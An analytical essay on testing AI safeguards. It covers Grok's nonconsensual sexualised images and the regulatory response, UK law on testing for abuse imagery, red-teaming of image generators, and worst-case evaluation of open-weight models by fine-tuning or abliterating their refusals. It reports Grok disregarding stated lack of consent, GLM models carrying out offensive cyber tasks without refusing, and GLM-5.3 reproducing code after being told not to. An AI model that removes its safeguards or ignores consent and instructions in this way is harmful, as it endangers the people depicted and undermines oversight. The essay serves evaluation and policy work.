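Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The non-profit AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger.

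A picture of someone in a swimsuit isn't necessarily illegal, and a model can only roughly estimate the age of a person in an altered picture. But X was publishing the pictures, so outsiders could see that the safeguards were failing, which they can't do with a private copy of a model.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Duckworth (2026), in *X Marks The Spot*, explains that Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the pictures, but a gap in the law kept it from directly investigating xAI, the company that built Grok. The data protection regulator opened its own investigation into both companies in February.

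In October, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok and moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, describes tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users stated that the people had not consented. The article doesn't make clear whether the tests came before or after the new restrictions. Either way, Grok failed to use the information about consent in the prompt, which a picture can't show.

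The provider could have fixed that for all later requests by adding a prompt filter or output classifier to its servers, and a regulator knew which company to contact. Nobody can fix the millions of downloaded models that imitate real people this way. Grok's record shows, however, that a provider may be slow to fix a model it hosts.

### What testers may not produce

British law treats child abuse images the same whether or not they show a real child. Since 1994, it has covered "pseudo-photographs", which Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* defines as images that appear to be photographs. A tester who finds that a safeguard fails may therefore have committed a crime. IWF (2025) points out that this can happen even if the tester produces the image inadvertently.

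AISI writes that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a developer can test the prompt filter with the generator switched off, or check the output classifier on lawful pictures. Child-protection groups help with the surrounding safeguards. Thorn, an American non-profit, has published Safety by Design principles, and Civitai reported the uploads it blocked as part of its commitment to them. Such reports show that a company is enforcing its rules, but not whether a generator can produce the material.

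Testing safeguards separately can overstate how well they work together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed chained safeguards together for a language model, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had implied. Nobody can lawfully run the equivalent test for child abuse images without special permission.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government grant that permission through regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for an expert group to prevent leaks and support the researchers, who may find the work distressing.

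The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until the government makes the regulations and authorises someone. The government appears to have published none by early December, so developers still have to test indirectly.

The Act also covers the generators themselves. Since the same day, it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for faking intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Developers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who hadn't consented, which gives them a legal reason to test their safeguards and keep records. A separate ban on generators made for child abuse images carries up to five years, but it was listed as not yet in force in the text of the Act published in August.

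### Which text methods carry over

Expert probing, crowdsourcing and automated attacks, three of Anthropic's seven methods for red teaming, have counterparts for image and video generators. *ART* automates red teaming by combining language models, models that interpret pictures, and detectors for particular kinds of harm. It contrasts this with Adversarial Nibbler, a project in which experts and members of the public judged prompts and pictures by hand.

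The grader has to judge the prompt and the picture separately, because the combination determines what has gone wrong:

| | Acceptable picture | Prohibited picture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | Normal use | The generator failed an ordinary user |
| Harmful prompt | The attack failed | The attack succeeded |

An attack success rate covers only the bottom row, so a generator could resist every attack and still regularly produce prohibited pictures for people who didn't ask for them.

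Repeated attempts also matter, since the same prompt produces a different picture each time. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 8 of 15 swimsuit pictures, so a tester who made only one would have had a 47% chance of missing the error. With three independent pictures, the chance would have been 10%.

Outputs are harder to check for video than for single images. Suppose a classifier examines every frame, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and blocks a clip if it flags any frame. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, so if the errors were independent, the classifier would block 1 − 0.999^240, or about 21%, of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that suits single images may still block too many videos.

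Some methods don't transfer to child abuse images. Anthropic graded its weapons trials by comparing each answer with what an unguarded model would write, but a tester without authorisation can't lawfully create abuse images to use as a baseline. Retraining a generator or classifier on successful attacks has the same legal problem, because the developer would have to keep the images.

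## Assessing an open-weight release when its safeguards can be removed

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, so a low rate of harmful answers from the published version is weak evidence of what an attacker could get. Developers and governments should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards.

As a formula, the worst case for a model with weights θ is

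W(θ) = max C(m(θ)), taken over every change m that an attacker could make.

m(θ) is the model after the change, and C measures how well it does something dangerous. Nobody can try every change, so a tester's best result is only a lower bound on W. Testing the published version gives the weakest bound, because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows as models get larger. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

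### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role in testing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

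OpenAI began by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training involved using a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. OpenAI didn't publish the retrained versions.

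The team compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

| Compared with | Retrained gpt-oss in biology | Retrained gpt-oss in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the other three; about equal on an outside group's tests | Never better |
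| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 | Usually the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on questions about making biological weapons, worse at fixing laboratory procedures | No comparison |

The biology results show why testing only the published version isn't enough. On the questions about biological weapons, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

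The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The published model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. On the most realistic tests, which simulate a whole network, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

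OpenAI released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even with this training. OpenAI had also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well.

The team didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might get further. For biology, the team compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what someone could get by jailbreaking the released version. If the safeguards on hosted models work well, attackers can get less than that from them, and the open release adds more than the comparison suggests.

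The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers a later open release and uses a much stronger set of competitors. It compares Beam with 12 other open models, including gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3, on biology. On the tests with free-form answers, another AI model records refusals separately from correctness, which helps distinguish a model that refuses to help from one that lacks the ability. Beam's developers rated its effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

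### Chinese models as published

Independent testers often examine open weights without altering them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested GLM-5.2 this way after Z.ai released it in June 2026. The centre downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests that stated a malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that weren't framed as openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones.

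CAISI calls these results a lower bound because it tried only prompts and didn't test an abliterated copy. For a decision about release, the capability scores matter more. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 already complied with such requests, so removing its refusals probably wouldn't raise the score much.

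Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploit benchmarks, and that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. Anyone with similar skill, data and computing power could have started from GLM-5.2's public weights and perhaps made similar gains. OpenAI found that cyber training barely helped gpt-oss, but it isn't safe to assume the same of other models.

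SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2 sounds more alarming than CAISI's. The non-profit found that the model refused none of its offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, had no stated criminal purpose, because a refusal rate depends heavily on how many of the requests include one. In joint tests with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI also found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

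The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multistage attacks. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the model completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in an assessment with different scenarios. In other tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so some correct answers may overstate its ability with unfamiliar software.

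Several groups have estimated how long it takes open-weight models to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a gap of six to seven months. The groups used different tests, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. All the estimates suggest that a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model will reach open weights in well under a year.

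### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own service, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations.

Z.ai could still have withheld the weights if its partners had found something alarming, and defenders had a chance to look for flaws in their own software before attackers got the same tool. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company also promised to audit selected open-source projects.

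But two weeks is a short time to find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the patches. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders who can use the closed models already have that long to prepare, and another two weeks adds only about a tenth to it. Defenders without access to a closed model may get only the two weeks, and only Z.ai's partners could use the start of that period.

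The delay also couldn't make the safeguards permanent. CNA reports that Z.ai added three: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with a downloaded copy, and outside developers removed the refusals within days. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service.

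Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, which is unsurprising given that Z.ai helped write the framework. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies.
- **Yellow:** the developer should stage or restrict the release, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers or by offering the model as a hosted service while it considers publishing the weights.
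- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

Delaying a release can help a developer work out which zone a model belongs in, but it doesn't change the model's zone to a safer one. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, anyone could get altered copies, so the release made sense only if Z.ai considered the risk from those copies acceptable. The framework doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone or include the test results behind the decision to release it.

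### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release often argue that a dangerous ability is a reason to withhold a model only if attackers can't already get that ability elsewhere. The argument runs as follows:

1. A release is responsible only for harm that wouldn't have happened without it.
2. Attackers already have other models, search engines and human experts.
3. The risk to count is therefore the difference between what the model allows without safeguards and what attackers can already do.
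4. Publishing the weights also has benefits.
5. If the benefits outweigh the added risk, the developer should publish.

The third step uses the same idea as capability gain on the jailbreak severity scales, and it rightly keeps us from blaming a model for repeating what is in a textbook. But the result depends on what counts as already available. A closed model with good classifiers and identity checks is much less available to attackers than to ordinary customers. GLM-5.3 seemed to add almost nothing compared with Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, but it added a lot compared with what attackers could actually use.

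The benefits of releasing open weights are easier to underestimate. Tse and colleagues list research that needs access to a model's internals, use in places without reliable internet, better support for neglected languages, and less dependence on a few companies. Open weights can also help with security. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

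The last step is the hardest because there is no common unit for comparing a benefit, such as a hospital being able to keep its records in-house, with a risk, such as a slightly higher chance of a pandemic. Releasing weights is also irreversible, while a developer that waits can still release them later. The less certain the estimate of added risk, the stronger this reason for waiting, at least while new tests could still change the decision.

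### When every small step passes

A rule that looks only at added risk can approve a series of releases that together go too far. Write W0 for the best open model today and W1, W2 and so on for the models that follow, each a little more capable. The increases add up to

(W1 − W0) + (W2 − W1) + … + (Wn − Wn−1) = Wn − W0,

and the sum has no upper limit, however small each term is. Suppose that a score of 100 means a novice could carry out a catastrophic attack, that the best open model scores 40, and that the rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 points. The twelfth release can reach 100 without anyone having broken the rule.

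Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also looking at a model's absolute risk. The baseline has already moved a long way, so a model that would have been a large step in 2025 can look unremarkable a year later. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and its contemporaries in 2025, and by November 2026 the developers of Beam were comparing their model with GLM-5.3.

A defender of the rule can reply that blocking the twelfth model prevents only the last 5 points of harm, because a model that scores 95 is already public. That is correct for a single developer acting alone, but the same reasoning could have justified releasing each of the previous eleven models. An absolute limit solves this only if enough developers keep to it, so the problem is more one of coordination than of measurement.

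The limit can also change. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the acceptable level of capability depends on who can use the model, where they can run it, and how well society can withstand attacks. They recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, and periodic reviews of whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to release. Better defences could raise the limit. Using 5-point steps, as in the example, also means assuming that harm grows smoothly. If a novice needs help with every stage of an attack, the model that supplies the last missing stage may enable far more damage than its small increase in score suggests.

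### Restricting release, or something else

Some people would stop open release above a certain capability. Their best argument is that the developer gives up the control that every later safeguard depends on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, as a research priority for open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High capability level, and that continuing to release them safely would take new methods. But a limit binds only the developers who accept it, so even if every American company had adopted one in 2026, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.3.

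Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting weights addresses the wrong problem. Hosted models can also lose their refusals through fine-tuning, so the weakness isn't limited to open weights. The two cases differ, though, because a company that hosts the fine-tuning can still check the data and the finished model. Restricting weights may therefore still be worthwhile if it closes an easier route than hosted fine-tuning.

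Gomes's other argument is harder to answer. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud regions with the necessary kind of chip. If companies stop publishing weights, organisations elsewhere have to depend on foreign services or turn to unofficial channels and suppliers with less oversight. Gomes would instead put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can verify and record what runs on them. That might detect large training runs, but it seems much less promising for abliteration. Abliteration needs so little computing that a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary work, and chips already in use don't have the feature.

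In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. They also want to build up American alternatives. These measures could protect the government from hidden flaws in the Chinese models. They would not address misuse, because criminals could still use the models outside federal work, and altered copies of American open-weight models would raise the same concern.

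European rules focus on the developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Open weights don't exempt such a model. According to Tse and colleagues, the Act's code of practice calls for the provider to evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Someone who alters the model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

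Gomes argues that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as a significant change, and that the stricter duties may not apply to smaller models at all. The claim about significant change is debatable, because removing the refusals from a very capable model could well change its systemic risk. In practice the classification may not matter much, since someone who publishes an altered model under a pseudonym is unlikely to register as its provider.

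Combining staged release with protection for likely victims relies less on attackers leaving safeguards in place. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made society's ability to withstand misuse a separate research area because prevention had left too many gaps. Their priorities include patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which work whichever model the attacker used. A few months' warning from a closed model is useful only if someone uses that time to strengthen defenses. For other harms, little can be done in advance. For example, no patch can stop someone from making a fake nude of a person whose photos are already online.
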